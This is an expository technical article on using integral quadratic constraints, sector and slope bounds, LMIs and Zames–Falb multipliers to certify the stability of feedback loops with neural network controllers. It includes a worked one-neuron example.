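# Integral quadratic constraints for feedback loops that contain neural networks

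## Feedback loops, neural networks and quadratic constraints

An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) is an inequality that every input-output pair of a component satisfies. It bounds a quadratic function of the two signals, summed or integrated over time. Control engineers use IQCs to prove that a feedback loop is stable when part of the loop is hard to analyse exactly, such as a saturating valve, a communication delay or a neural network. They replace the exact description of that part with the inequalities and test whether any component that satisfies them could destabilise the loop. If none could, the real component cannot either. The test is a convex optimisation problem, and a solution to it proves that the loop is stable. However, a stable loop may fail the test because many other components satisfy the same inequalities. This gap between what is true of a loop and what the method can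 prove is called conservatism.

### The loop

The plant is the physical system under control, for example a pendulum or a car. Its state x is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future motion; for a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. At regular instants k = 0, 1, 2, … a controller measures the state and computes an input u(k), here a torque. For a linear plant the state follows the rule

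x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

with fixed matrices A and B, and the controller is a function, u(k) = π(x(k)). In the loops considered here π is a neural network. Engineers may have trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, or trained it to imitate a controller that is too slow to run in real time.

An equilibrium is a state xₑ that the rule above maps to itself when the input is uₑ = π(xₑ). The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. If that set is the whole state space, the stability is global. A network controller often stabilises only part of the space, and the practical problem is then to certify as large a part as possible.

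Another measure, the ℓ2 gain, describes how strongly disturbances such as wind gusts affect the output of a loop. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squared values over all time steps, and its size is the square root of its energy. The ℓ2 gain is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size for a loop that starts at rest. For example, the loop x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + d(k), with x as its output, has gain 2. A disturbance held at 1 for a long time pushes the state towards 2, so the ratio approaches 2, and no disturbance gives a higher ratio. The output's energy is therefore at most four times the disturbance's energy.

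Simulation cannot settle whether such a loop is stable, because each run covers only one start, one version of the plant and a finite time. For example, the plant x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) + u(k) has a state that grows by a fifth at every step without control. With a single-neuron controller, u = −tanh(x), the state shrinks to zero from any start between about −4.9995 and 4.9995 and grows without limit from any start beyond those two points. A thousand simulations from random starts between −4 and 4 all converge and do not reveal the boundary. A run that starts at 5 has moved only to 5.002 after ten steps, so the loop appears to be at rest, but the state has passed 9 after fifty. It is possible to plot the behavior from every start when the loop has one state, but not when it has four states, an uncertain actuator and a delay.

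*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) cites this lack of formal guarantees as the reason to go beyond Monte Carlo simulation in safety-critical applications. *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Megretski and Rantzer, 1995) treats formal analysis as a complement to experiment, since it can identify the parameter combinations most worth testing.

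### Separating the weights from the activations

A feedforward network looks like one complicated function, but almost all of it is linear. The only nonlinear parts are the activation functions, the scalar functions such as tanh or ReLU that each neuron applies to its own input. (ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero.)

Consider a network with two layers of two neurons that maps a two-dimensional state x to a single input u. Write v₁ and v₂ for the inputs of the neurons in the first layer, v₃ and v₄ for those in the second, and w₁ to w₄ for the four outputs. With weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and biases b₁, b₂, b₃ the network computes

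(v₁, v₂) = W₁ x + b₁,

(v₃, v₄) = W₂ (w₁, w₂) + b₂,

u = W₃ (w₃, w₄) + b₃,

where wᵢ = φ(vᵢ) for each neuron and φ is the activation function. The three linear equations fit into one matrix, which Yin and colleagues call N. Its columns correspond to the quantities that go in, its rows to those that come out:

| | x | w₁, w₂ | w₃, w₄ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | 0 | 0 | W₃ | b₃ |
| **v₁, v₂** | W₁ | 0 | 0 | b₁ |
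| **v₃, v₄** | 0 | W₂ | 0 | b₂ |

Here N has five rows and seven columns. Fifteen of its 35 entries are the weights and biases of the network, and the rest are zero. N and four copies of φ reproduce the network exactly. The same holds for a deeper or wider network, with a larger N and more copies of φ.

The biases disappear if one measures every signal from its equilibrium value. Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) make this shift in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* by replacing each activation function with φ(v + vₑ) − φ(vₑ), where vₑ is the neuron's input at equilibrium. The shifted function passes through the origin even for activations such as the sigmoid, whose value at zero is one half. However, neurons with different equilibrium inputs now have different shifted functions, so constraints that depend on all neurons applying the same function no longer hold. This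 problem does not arise in a network without biases whose equilibrium is the origin.

With all signals now denoting deviations from equilibrium, the network's output equation can go straight into the plant:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B W₃ (w₃(k), w₄(k)),

(v₁, v₂) = W₁ x,  (v₃, v₄) = W₂ (w₁, w₂),

wᵢ = φᵢ(vᵢ) for i = 1, …, 4.

The first two lines describe a linear system with input w and output v. The third closes the loop through four scalar functions that act separately. Control theorists call a linear system in feedback with simple nonlinear functions a Lur'e system. They had studied such systems for decades before anyone put a neural network in one, and their results still apply.

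### Sector and slope bounds

Two facts about the activation functions do most of the work. A function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if

α ≤ φ(v)/v ≤ β for every v ≠ 0,

which means that its graph lies between the lines through the origin with slopes α and β. It satisfies the slope bound [μ, ν] if

μ ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b))/(a − b) ≤ ν for every a ≠ b,

so that every chord of the graph has a slope between μ and ν.

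For tanh, both intervals are [0, 1]. Its derivative, 1 − tanh²(v), lies between 0 and 1, and so does the slope of any chord, because that slope equals the derivative at some point between the chord's ends. Placing one end of the chord at 0 gives the sector bound, because tanh(0) = 0. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so we check its chords directly. The slope is 1 between two positive points and 0 between two negative points. Between a negative point a and a positive point b, it is b/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1.

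A slope bound implies the same sector bound for any function through the origin, but the converse is false. For example, v·sin²(v) lies in the sector [0, 1] because its ratio to v is sin²(v), but its slope is unbounded. A sector bound also allows the function to change from one time step to the next. An analysis that uses only sector bounds therefore covers many functions that are much less regular than tanh. At v = 2, tanh gives about 0.96, while the sector allows any output from 0 to 2.

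This looseness can make a stability proof impossible. In the one-neuron loop above, the sector [0, 1] contains the zero function, and the state grows by 20% at each step when the neuron's output is zero. No proof based on that sector can therefore succeed, although the loop is stable near its equilibrium. The remedy is a local bound, which holds only while the neuron's input stays in a given interval. For example, tanh(v)/v is at least 0.76 for inputs between −1 and 1.

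### From bounds to integral quadratic constraints

A sector bound is easier to use as a quadratic inequality. With w = φ(v), it reads

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0.

The product is non-negative exactly when w lies between αv and βv. For the sector [0, 1], the inequality reduces to w(v − w) ≥ 0. For tanh at v = 2, w is about 0.964, so the product is 0.964 × 1.036, or about 1. For ReLU, w is always either 0 or v, so the product is always zero. Because the inequality holds with equality, ReLU satisfies further constraints that tanh does not.

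Four neurons supply four such inequalities. Multiplying each by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and adding them gives another true inequality,

λ₁ w₁(v₁ − w₁) + … + λ₄ w₄(v₄ − w₄) ≥ 0,

whatever the weights. An analyst can leave the weights open and let an optimisation routine choose the ones that make a proof possible. Such a family of valid inequalities has a free parameter, the multiplier, and here the multiplier is the list of λᵢ. It is static, because it relates only signals at the same instant.

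To use a slope bound one has to compare two points on the graph, and a loop in motion provides them at successive time steps, v(k−1) and v(k). The inequality then needs a memory of the previous step. An IQC supplies it with a filter, a stable linear system that runs alongside the component purely for the analysis. The filter takes in v and w and produces a signal r:

ψ(k+1) = F ψ(k) + G₁ v(k) + G₂ w(k),

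r(k) = H ψ(k) + J₁ v(k) + J₂ w(k),  ψ(0) = 0.

The component satisfies the IQC given by this filter and a symmetric matrix M if

r(0)ᵀM r(0) + r(1)ᵀM r(1) + … + r(T)ᵀM r(T) ≥ 0 for every T ≥ 0

and for every input. The sector inequality is the special case without memory, in which each term of the sum is non-negative by itself. Dynamic multipliers, whose filters have memory, can express facts that hold only for the sum.

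The following fact is of that sort. Let φ be any increasing function through the origin and let Φ(v) be the area under its graph from 0 to v. Because φ increases, Φ is convex and lies above its tangents, which gives

w(k)·(v(k) − v(k−1)) ≥ Φ(v(k)) − Φ(v(k−1)).

When we sum over time with v(−1) = 0, everything on the right cancels except Φ(v(T)), which is never negative. So the running sum on the left is never negative, although single terms can be. Adding the upper slope bound turns this inequality into the off-by-one IQC, the simplest member of the Zames–Falb family of multipliers.

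Megretski and Rantzer distinguish two strengths of constraint. A hard IQC holds over every finite horizon T, as in the definition above. A soft IQC is guaranteed to hold only for the sum over infinite time, and only for signals of finite energy. The table illustrates both with the same increasing function, tanh. It shows three running sums for the inputs 2, 1, 3, 0, with every later input zero. Sum A adds up w(k)·(v(k) − v(k−1)). Sum B adds up w(k−1)·(v(k−1) − v(k)). Sum C adds up (w(k) − w(k−1))·v(k).

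| k | v | w | Sum A | Sum B | Sum C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.93 | 0 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.16 | −0.56 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Sum B ends at 2.43 but is negative at k = 2. The convexity argument guarantees only its final value, so the constraint is soft. Sum C has the same final value as Sum B for every input of finite energy. At any time T, it exceeds Sum B by w(T)·v(T), which is always large enough to keep Sum C from going negative, so Sum C is a hard IQC.

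Whether an IQC is hard or soft depends on how one splits it into a filter and a matrix. Seiler, Packard and Balas drew attention to this dependence, which they believed the literature had overlooked, in *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*. They also proved that a hard version exists for a large class of multipliers. Pauli and colleagues later constructed hard versions for Zames–Falb multipliers that compare a signal with its future values, of which Sums B and C are the smallest example. Static multipliers seldom cause trouble. *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that, under a mild sign condition, a constraint with a constant multiplier holds over every finite horizon if it holds over infinite time.

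The distinction matters because the most direct stability proofs follow the loop from its start to some time T and need the constraint to hold at T. The *Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) bases its time-domain theorems on hard constraints for this reason. Hard versions do not always exist, and *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) shows how to use soft constraints over a finite horizon. Yin et al. and Pauli et al. both use hard IQCs.

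Much of the older literature writes IQCs in the frequency domain. Let v̂ and ŵ be the Fourier transforms of the two signals, which split each signal into oscillations of frequency ω. The constraint is then

∫ (v̂, ŵ)* Π(ω) (v̂, ŵ) dω ≥ 0,

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose and the multiplier Π is a matrix that may vary with frequency. By Parseval's theorem, which equates the energy of a signal with the energy of its transform, this is equivalent to the soft form in the time domain. Megretski and Rantzer describe it as a virtual experiment: send a test signal of finite energy through the component, pass its input and output through a stable filter with two outputs, and compare the energies of those outputs.

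### One list for many components

Sector and slope bounds are enough for the activation functions alone, but a real loop contains other difficult components. The more general IQC framework is worth adopting because it covers both.

An actuator that saturates passes small commands unchanged and cuts off large ones. Its graph lies in the sector [0, 1] and its chords have slopes in [0, 1], so every constraint that follows from those two bounds holds for it as well as for a tanh neuron. Unmodelled dynamics are the vibrations and lags that an engineer leaves out of the plant model. If they are linear, do not change over time and have gain at most 1, then |ŵ| ≤ |v̂| at each frequency, so the integral of |v̂|² − |ŵ|² times any non-negative function of frequency is non-negative. A delay changes the timing of an oscillation but not its magnitude, so |ŵ| = |v̂|. If the delay is at most θ₀, the difference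 between the delayed and original signals is also small at low frequencies, with |ŵ − v̂|² at most 4 sin²(ωθ₀/2)·|v̂|² up to the frequency π/θ₀.

The analyst gathers these parts into one uncertainty block, called Δ, and leaves everything linear and known outside it. Seiler and colleagues describe the next step as removing the block, which means treating its output as an external signal that can take any form the constraints allow. Any property that holds for all such signals also holds for the real loop, because the block's real output is one of them.

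If the matrices M₁, …, Mₘ each define a valid IQC for the same block with a common filter, so does λ₁M₁ + … + λₘMₘ for any non-negative weights, a property that *Trajectory-based Robustness Analysis for Nonlinear Systems* (2023) also uses. Adding constraints therefore never weakens the analysis, provided that the optimisation remains small enough to solve.

Megretski and Rantzer show how much the choice of constraints can matter, using a loop that contains a saturating actuator and no network. The plant is linear, with transfer function s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1), and the designer wants to know how large the feedback gain k can be. With the sector constraint alone, the analysis certifies stability for gains below about 8.12. Adding Popov's constraint, which uses the fact that the saturation does not change over time, raises the limit to about 8.90. A Zames–Falb multiplier, which uses the fact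 that the saturation is monotone and odd, certifies stability for every positive gain, so the lower limits came entirely from the description of the saturation. If the loop also contains an unknown delay, a crude bound that uses only the gain of the delayed saturation certifies no more than k ≈ 1.37, however short the delay.

They also note that, in general, if no choice of weights yields a proof, then some bounded component satisfies every constraint on the list and destabilises the loop. The search over weights therefore adds no conservatism. However, the destabilising component may not resemble a tanh neuron at all, in which case only a better list of constraints will help.

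### Lyapunov functions, LMIs and semidefinite programs

The constraints describe the awkward parts of a loop. To turn them into a proof of stability one needs a quantity that must decrease, and this is the role of a Lyapunov function: an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. If such a function exists, the state has to approach the equilibrium, and nobody needs to compute a single trajectory. The usual candidate is V(x) = xᵀPx with a positive definite matrix P, whose level sets are ellipsoids. If V decreases throughout one of these ellipsoids, a trajectory that starts inside never leaves, and the whole ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction. A quadratic constraint enters by addition. Suppose that

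V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + λ·w(v − w) < 0

for all states and neuron outputs other than zero, including outputs that no real neuron would produce. For a real neuron in the sector [0, 1] the last term is non-negative, so the difference before it must be negative. If the constraint has a filter, the state of the filter joins the state of the plant, and V becomes a function of both.

The left side of that inequality is a quadratic form in x and w, so its symmetric matrix has to be negative definite, meaning that the form is negative for every non-zero vector. The unknowns P and λ enter the matrix affinely, meaning that they are only multiplied by known numbers and added up, so the requirement is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). For example, the matrix with p and q on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places is positive definite exactly when p > 0 and pq > 1. These conditions describe the region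 above one branch of a hyperbola. The region is convex, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. The solution set of every LMI is convex.

A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and interior-point algorithms solve it in time polynomial in its size. Yin and colleagues minimise the trace of P, the sum of its diagonal entries, because a small P corresponds to a large ellipsoid and hence to a large certified region. They also require a margin of 10⁻⁶ so that the inequality holds strictly. Anyone can check the solver's solution by computing the eigenvalues of the resulting matrices. If the solver finds no solution, the loop may or may not be stable.

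### Origins

*Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017), a lecture from Lund University's engineering faculty, LTH, traces the problem to the Soviet engineers Lur'e and Postnikov, who in 1944 studied which linear systems remain stable in feedback with a scalar nonlinear function. In 1949 Aizerman conjectured that the loop is stable for every nonlinearity in a sector if it is stable for every constant gain in that sector. Kalman made a similar conjecture for slope bounds in 1957. Both conjectures are false, so checking every constant gain between 0 and 1 does not prove that a loop with a tanh neuron is stable. Popov found a valid criterion in 1960, and in 1968 George Zames and Peter Falb published the multipliers now named after them, which apply to monotone, slope-bounded functions.

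The term "integral quadratic constraint" comes from Vladimir Yakubovich. *Integral quadratic constraints*, a project page at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, dates the notion to the 1960s, while Megretski and Rantzer place his explicit use of the name in the 1970s. Their 1995 report, later published as a journal article (Megretski and Rantzer, 1997), brought the scattered results under one stability theorem. It removed causality conditions that had limited the older multiplier theory and included a catalogue of constraints for common components. The timing was good because fast interior-point algorithms for LMIs had just become available.

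Researchers began applying neural networks to control in the same years. Levin and Narendra (1993), in *Control of nonlinear dynamical systems using neural networks*, used nonlinear control theory to design network controllers that stabilise a system around an equilibrium, and supplemented the theory with simulations. Suykens and Vandewalle (1995), in *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, came closer to the present method. They treated recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into their inputs, as alternating sequences of linear operators and sector-bounded static nonlinear operators, and derived sufficient conditions for global stability. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, extended this work from checking stability to imposing it on the network. Steil and Ritter (1999), in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent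 neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, combined Popov's theorem with LMIs to find how far the weights of a recurrent network can vary while stability remains guaranteed.

Yin and colleagues attribute the later revival of network controllers to advances in deep learning, including policy gradient methods (a branch of reinforcement learning) and behavioural cloning, in which a network imitates recorded actions. Their paper analysed such controllers using local bounds and the off-by-one IQC. To the knowledge of Pauli and colleagues, it was the first to analyse neural networks with constraints that link one time step to another.

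## A loop with one neuron, worked by hand

The loop

v(k+1) = 0.9 v(k) − K tanh(v(k−1))

contains one neuron and one adjustable number, the gain K > 0. It is small enough that we can compute both what is true of it and what a certificate can prove. Without the neuron, v loses a tenth of its value at each step. The neuron pushes v towards zero but acts on a measurement that is one step old. If K is large, the push arrives too late and too hard, and v overshoots.

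Near the origin tanh(v) is close to v, so the loop behaves like v(k+1) = 0.9 v(k) − K v(k−1). Its solutions grow or shrink like powers of the roots of z² − 0.9z + K = 0. Once K exceeds 0.2025, the roots are complex and have modulus √K. Small oscillations die out for K < 1 and grow for K > 1. At K = 1 they persist, with a period of about 5.7 steps. For K > 1 the state stays bounded, because the neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, but it never comes to rest. No sound method can certify the loop for K > 1, so the question is how close to 1 a proof can get.

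### The stability and gain theorem

The proof rests on a general theorem, which Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, state as a lemma for any component with a hard IQC. Let d be a disturbance and e the output whose size matters. Stack the plant state x and the filter state ψ into one vector x̂. The next state, the filter output r and the output e are then all linear functions of x̂, w and d:

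x̂(k+1) = Â x̂(k) + B̂₁ w(k) + B̂₂ d(k),

r(k) = Ĉ₁ x̂(k) + D̂₁₁ w(k) + D̂₁₂ d(k),

e(k) = Ĉ₂ x̂(k) + D̂₂₁ w(k) + D̂₂₂ d(k).

Write V(x̂) = x̂ᵀPx̂ and let x̂⁺ stand for the next state. The theorem has three hypotheses. Every start and every disturbance must produce exactly one trajectory, a property called well-posedness. The component must satisfy the hard IQC given by the filter and the matrix M. Finally, there must be a positive semidefinite matrix P and a number γ such that

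V(x̂⁺) − V(x̂) + |e|² − γ²|d|² + rᵀMr < 0

for every choice of x̂, w and d that is not entirely zero. Then, without a disturbance, the state converges to zero from every start, and the ℓ2 gain from d to e is below γ.

The inequality is an LMI in P, M and γ². Stated in full, the matrix

[Â B̂₁ B̂₂]ᵀ P [Â B̂₁ B̂₂] − diag(P, 0, γ²I) + [Ĉ₂ D̂₂₁ D̂₂₂]ᵀ [Ĉ₂ D̂₂₁ D̂₂₂] + [Ĉ₁ D̂₁₁ D̂₁₂]ᵀ M [Ĉ₁ D̂₁₁ D̂₁₂]

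has to be negative definite.

The proof takes a few lines. Because the inequality is strict, it leaves some room: for a small enough ε > 0 we can replace P by P + εI, which makes V positive for every non-zero state, and still have

V(x̂(k+1)) − V(x̂(k)) + r(k)ᵀM r(k) + |e(k)|² + ε|x̂(k)|² ≤ (γ² − ε)|d(k)|²

along every trajectory. This is the LMI multiplied out, with the actual signals of the loop in place of arbitrary vectors. Now add up these inequalities from k = 0 to k = T. The differences of V telescope, so only the last value and the first remain:

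V(x̂(T+1)) − V(x̂(0)) + Σ rᵀMr + Σ|e|² + ε Σ|x̂|² ≤ (γ² − ε) Σ|d|².

Two terms on the left are non-negative and can go. V(x̂(T+1)) is non-negative by construction, and Σ rᵀMr is non-negative because the component satisfies the IQC. Since T is arbitrary, this step needs a hard IQC. What remains is

ε Σ|x̂|² + Σ|e|² ≤ V(x̂(0)) + (γ² − ε) Σ|d|².

If d = 0, the sum of |x̂(k)|² stays below V(x̂(0))/ε however long the loop runs, so its terms tend to zero. The same bound applies to each term, so a trajectory that starts near the origin stays near it. If instead the loop starts at rest and d has finite energy, then V(x̂(0)) = 0 and the energy of e is at most (γ² − ε) times the energy of d, which is the claim about the gain.

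The argument does not require V to fall at every step. If a constraint with memory has a negative term rᵀMr at some time, V may rise then, because only the sum of these terms must be nonnegative. Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, point out that V is then not technically a Lyapunov function, although it serves the same purpose. They also prove a version that gives a convergence rate. This version replaces V(x̂) in the LMI with ρ²V(x̂) for some ρ < 1, and requires the constraint to hold for a sum in which the term at time t has weight ρ⁻²ᵗ. The distance to the equilibrium after k steps is then at most a constant times ρᵏ.

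### A certificate for K = 0.5

For small K one can find P without a computer. Let q(k) = w(k−1) be the neuron's previous output. The state is (v, q), and the loop becomes

v(k+1) = 0.9 v(k) − K q(k),  q(k+1) = w(k).

The only constraint for now is the sector bound, w(v − w) ≥ 0, which needs no filter. Take K = 0.5, give the constraint the weight λ = 1, and try

V = v² − 0.9vq + 0.6q².

The coefficient −0.9 makes the product vq cancel in the next line. The 0.6 is one of many values that work. Substituting the loop equations gives

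V(x̂⁺) − V(x̂) + w(v − w) = −0.19v² − 0.35q² + 0.19vw + 0.45qw − 0.4w²,

and completing the squares turns the right side into

−0.19(v − 0.5w)² − 0.35(q − 0.643w)² − 0.208w².

This is negative unless v, q and w are all zero, so the loop is stable for K = 0.5. The proof holds for every component in the sector [0, 1], including tanh.

The same V also bounds the gain. Let the disturbance enter as v(k+1) = 0.9v(k) − 0.5q(k) + d(k), and let e = v. With V and λ both multiplied by ten, the theorem's full inequality holds for γ = 10.5. The true gain is at least 10, because the neuron's output cannot exceed 1, so a large constant disturbance D drives v towards roughly 10D − 5, and the ratio of v to D approaches 10 as D grows. The bound of 10.5 is therefore at most 5% above the true gain.

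### The circle criterion

Guessing P becomes harder as K grows, and a test in the frequency domain shows exactly how far the sector bound can go. Consider an oscillation of frequency ω and write z = e^{iω}. The linear part of the loop multiplies such an oscillation by −K G(z), where

G(z) = 1/(z(z − 0.9)),

so that v̂ = −K G ŵ. Insert this into the sector inequality, summed over all time. By Parseval's theorem,

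Σ w(v − w) = −(1/2π) ∫ (1 + K Re G) |ŵ|² dω.

If 1 + K Re G is positive at every frequency, the right side is negative for every non-zero w of finite energy. A component in the sector always makes the sum non-negative, so no such w can circulate in the loop. The frequency condition is the circle criterion for the sector [0, 1].

The argument so far assumes that w has finite energy, which is part of what it is meant to prove. The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov (KYP) lemma removes this assumption. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) uses the discrete-time form of the lemma, which states that a strict inequality of this kind holds at all frequencies exactly when a corresponding LMI has a symmetric solution P. The theorem also requires P to be positive semidefinite, which is automatic here. If w = 0, the constraint term vanishes and the LMI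 requires only that V decrease along the loop without its neuron. That loop is stable, so P must be positive definite.

It remains to compute the real part. With c = cos ω,

1 + K Re G = [1.81 − 1.8c − K(1 + 0.9c − 2c²)] / (1.81 − 1.8c).

The denominator is positive for every c between −1 and 1. The criterion therefore holds if

K < (1.81 − 1.8c)/(1 + 0.9c − 2c²)

at every c for which the lower expression is positive. At c = 0.45, the frequency at which the real loop starts to oscillate, the right side equals 1. But it continues to fall beyond that point and reaches its minimum, 0.8358, at c ≈ 0.763. To check the minimum, note that the numerator above is quadratic in c and first touches zero when its discriminant vanishes, which leads to 8.81K² − 11.24K + 3.24 = 0. The larger root is 0.8358. (At the smaller root, 0.44, the numerator vanishes only at c ≈ 1.25, which is not a cosine.)

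The sector bound certifies the loop up to K ≈ 0.836, while the loop is at least locally stable up to 1. The proof fails at a frequency corresponding to a period of about nine steps, but the real loop is not at risk of oscillating with that period.

### What else satisfies the sector inequality

Something other than tanh must be responsible for the limit of 0.836, and in this loop we can name it. Consider the component

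w(k) = ½(v(k) + v(k−2)),

which averages its current input with the one from two steps before. It is linear and has memory, so it has little in common with a neuron. But for an input that begins at time 0,

Σ w(v − w) = ¼ Σ (v(k)² − v(k−2)²) = ¼ (v(T)² + v(T−1)²) ≥ 0,

so it satisfies the summed sector inequality over every finite horizon. With this component in place of tanh, the loop becomes unstable at K ≈ 0.8361. A proof that knows nothing about the neuron except the summed inequality must stop before that point, and the circle criterion comes within 0.0004 of it.

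The averaging component does not obey the sector bound at each instant, since w can be positive while v is negative. Components that do obey it have the form w(k) = g(k)v(k), with a gain g(k) between 0 and 1 that may change from step to step. Lessard and colleagues allow for this variation in their proof of the sector constraint, and *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2017) also notes it.

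How large can K be if the gain may vary freely? The sequences that grow fastest use only the extreme gains 0 and 1. After a step with gain 0 the new value of v is 0.9 times the old one, so the last two values of v always stand in the same ratio and only their size matters. Between one such step and the next, that size changes by the factor

0.9, 0.81 − K, 0.729 − 1.8K or 0.656 − 2.43K + K²,

according to whether zero, one, two or three steps with gain 1 lie in between, and so on for longer runs. For K below 1.729/1.8 ≈ 0.961 every factor in this list has magnitude less than 1, and the loop converges whatever the gain does. At 0.961 the factor 0.729 − 1.8K reaches −1. A gain that repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0 then keeps the following oscillation going for ever:

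| k | v | gain | w | v − w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

The oscillation grows for larger K. So the gap between 0.836 and 1 has two causes. Between 0.836 and 0.961, the loop is stable for every component in the sector, but no single quadratic function V of (v, q) decreases for all of them. Between 0.961 and 1, the sector bound is too weak because it admits components that destabilise the loop.

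Tanh cannot produce the gains in the table. The ratio tanh(v)/v is largest near zero and falls as |v| grows, but the gain in the table is 0 at |v| = 0.15 and 1 at |v| = 0.9 and above. Even a fixed function through these points would have a chord of slope 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, while the chords of tanh have slopes of at most 1, so the missing information is the slope bound.

### The off-by-one constraint

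To use the slope bound, let p = v − w = v − tanh(v). Because no chord of tanh is steeper than 1, p never decreases when v increases, and neither does w. So if w is larger at one time than at another, p is at least as large at the first time as at the second.

The rearrangement inequality applies to pairs of lists of this kind. It states that the sum of products is largest when each entry of one list meets its own partner in the other, and that any reshuffling can only lower it. Take the lists

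0, w(0), w(1), …, w(T) and 0, p(0), p(1), …, p(T),

where the leading zeros represent the loop at rest before time 0. Shift the second list by one place and move its last entry, p(T), to the front. There p(T) meets the leading zero of the first list and contributes nothing. With p(−1) = 0 the inequality becomes

Σ w(k) p(k) ≥ Σ w(k) p(k−1),

with both sums running from 0 to T. The constraint holds for every T, so it is hard. Lessard and colleagues reach the same constraint through a running quantity that never becomes negative, in the manner of the convexity argument for increasing functions.

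The sector bound also gives Σ w(k)p(k) ≥ 0. Take 0.45 times the shifted inequality and 0.55 times the sector inequality and add them:

Σ w(k) [ (v(k) − w(k)) − 0.45 (v(k−1) − w(k−1)) ] ≥ 0.

Any weight between 0 and 1 could replace 0.45. A weight of 0 leaves only the sector constraint, and *Direct Synthesis of Iterative Algorithms With Bounds on Achievable Worst-Case Convergence Rate* (2019) notes the same about its version of this IQC.

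The oscillation in the table violates the new constraint. In that oscillation, w(k)p(k) is zero at every step, and w(k)p(k−1) equals 0.15 twice in each six-step cycle. Each cycle adds about −0.45 × 0.30 = −0.14 to the running sum, which falls without limit. The averaging component must also violate the constraint, because its loop is unstable at gains where stability can be proved from the constraint.

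That proof takes the same form as before. In the frequency domain p̂ = −(1 + KG)ŵ, and a delay of one step is division by z. The multiplier is thus M(z) = 1 − 0.45/z, and the criterion changes from Re(1 + KG) > 0 to

Re{ M(1 + KG) } > 0 at every frequency.

Consider K = 1 first. Since z + 1/z = 2c on the unit circle, z² − 0.9z + 1 equals z(2c − 0.9), and

1 + G = (2c − 0.9)/(z − 0.9).

Multiplying by M and taking the real part gives

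Re{ M(1 + G) } = (2c − 0.9)(−0.9c² + 1.405c − 0.45) / (1.81 − 1.8c).

The quadratic has the roots 0.45 and 10/9, so the numerator factors as

1.8 (c − 0.45)² (1.111 − c).

A square, and a factor that is positive because c never exceeds 1: the real part is non-negative everywhere and touches zero only at c = 0.45. For smaller gains, note that Re{M(1 + KG)} is affine in K. It equals 1 − K times its value at K = 0 plus K times its value at K = 1. At K = 0 it is just Re M = 1 − 0.45c, which is never below 0.55. Hence

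Re{ M(1 + KG) } ≥ 0.55 (1 − K) > 0 for 0 < K < 1.

The LMI now includes a third state, which stores p(k−1). By the KYP lemma it has a solution, so the theorem proves that the loop is globally stable for every K between 0 and 1. The loop becomes unstable at K = 1, so the certified limit now matches the actual one.

At K = 1, the only weight that works is h = 0.45. The factor 1 + G vanishes at c = 0.45, so Re{M(1 + G)} is zero there for any multiplier M. Unless h = 0.45, this zero is simple and the real part is negative on one side of it. Setting h = 0.45 makes the zero double, so the curve touches the axis without crossing it. For gains somewhat below 1, a whole interval of weights works, and an optimisation routine can find one.

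The proof used only the slope bound and tanh(0) = 0, so it holds unchanged for ReLU, a saturating actuator, and a saturation with different limits above and below zero.

### Longer memory

The shift by one step was convenient but not essential. The rearrangement inequality permits any shift, so Σ w(k)p(k) ≥ Σ w(k)p(k−j) for every j, and averages of these inequalities are also valid. The result is a family of hard IQCs,

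Σ w(k) [ p(k) − h₁p(k−1) − h₂p(k−2) − … ] ≥ 0,

with non-negative weights hⱼ whose sum is at most 1. Lessard and colleagues prove it for any finite number of non-zero weights. These are Zames–Falb multipliers that look only into the past. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also include comparisons with later values, and they use a filter that simply stores the last N values of v and w.

Carrasco and colleagues state the general result for multipliers M(z) = Σ mₖz⁻ᵏ, where k may be negative. The loop is stable if Re{M(1 + KG)} is positive at every frequency, the magnitudes |mₖ| add up to less than 2m₀, and every mₖ other than m₀ is zero or negative. Setting M = 1 gives the circle criterion. The multiplier M = 1 − 0.45/z meets both conditions on the coefficients, since its magnitudes add up to 1.45 and its only coefficient other than m₀ is negative. If the function is odd, as tanh is, the coefficients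 mₖ may also be positive. |w| and |p| then also rise and fall together, so the rearrangement inequality for the magnitudes bounds a shifted sum from below as well as from above.

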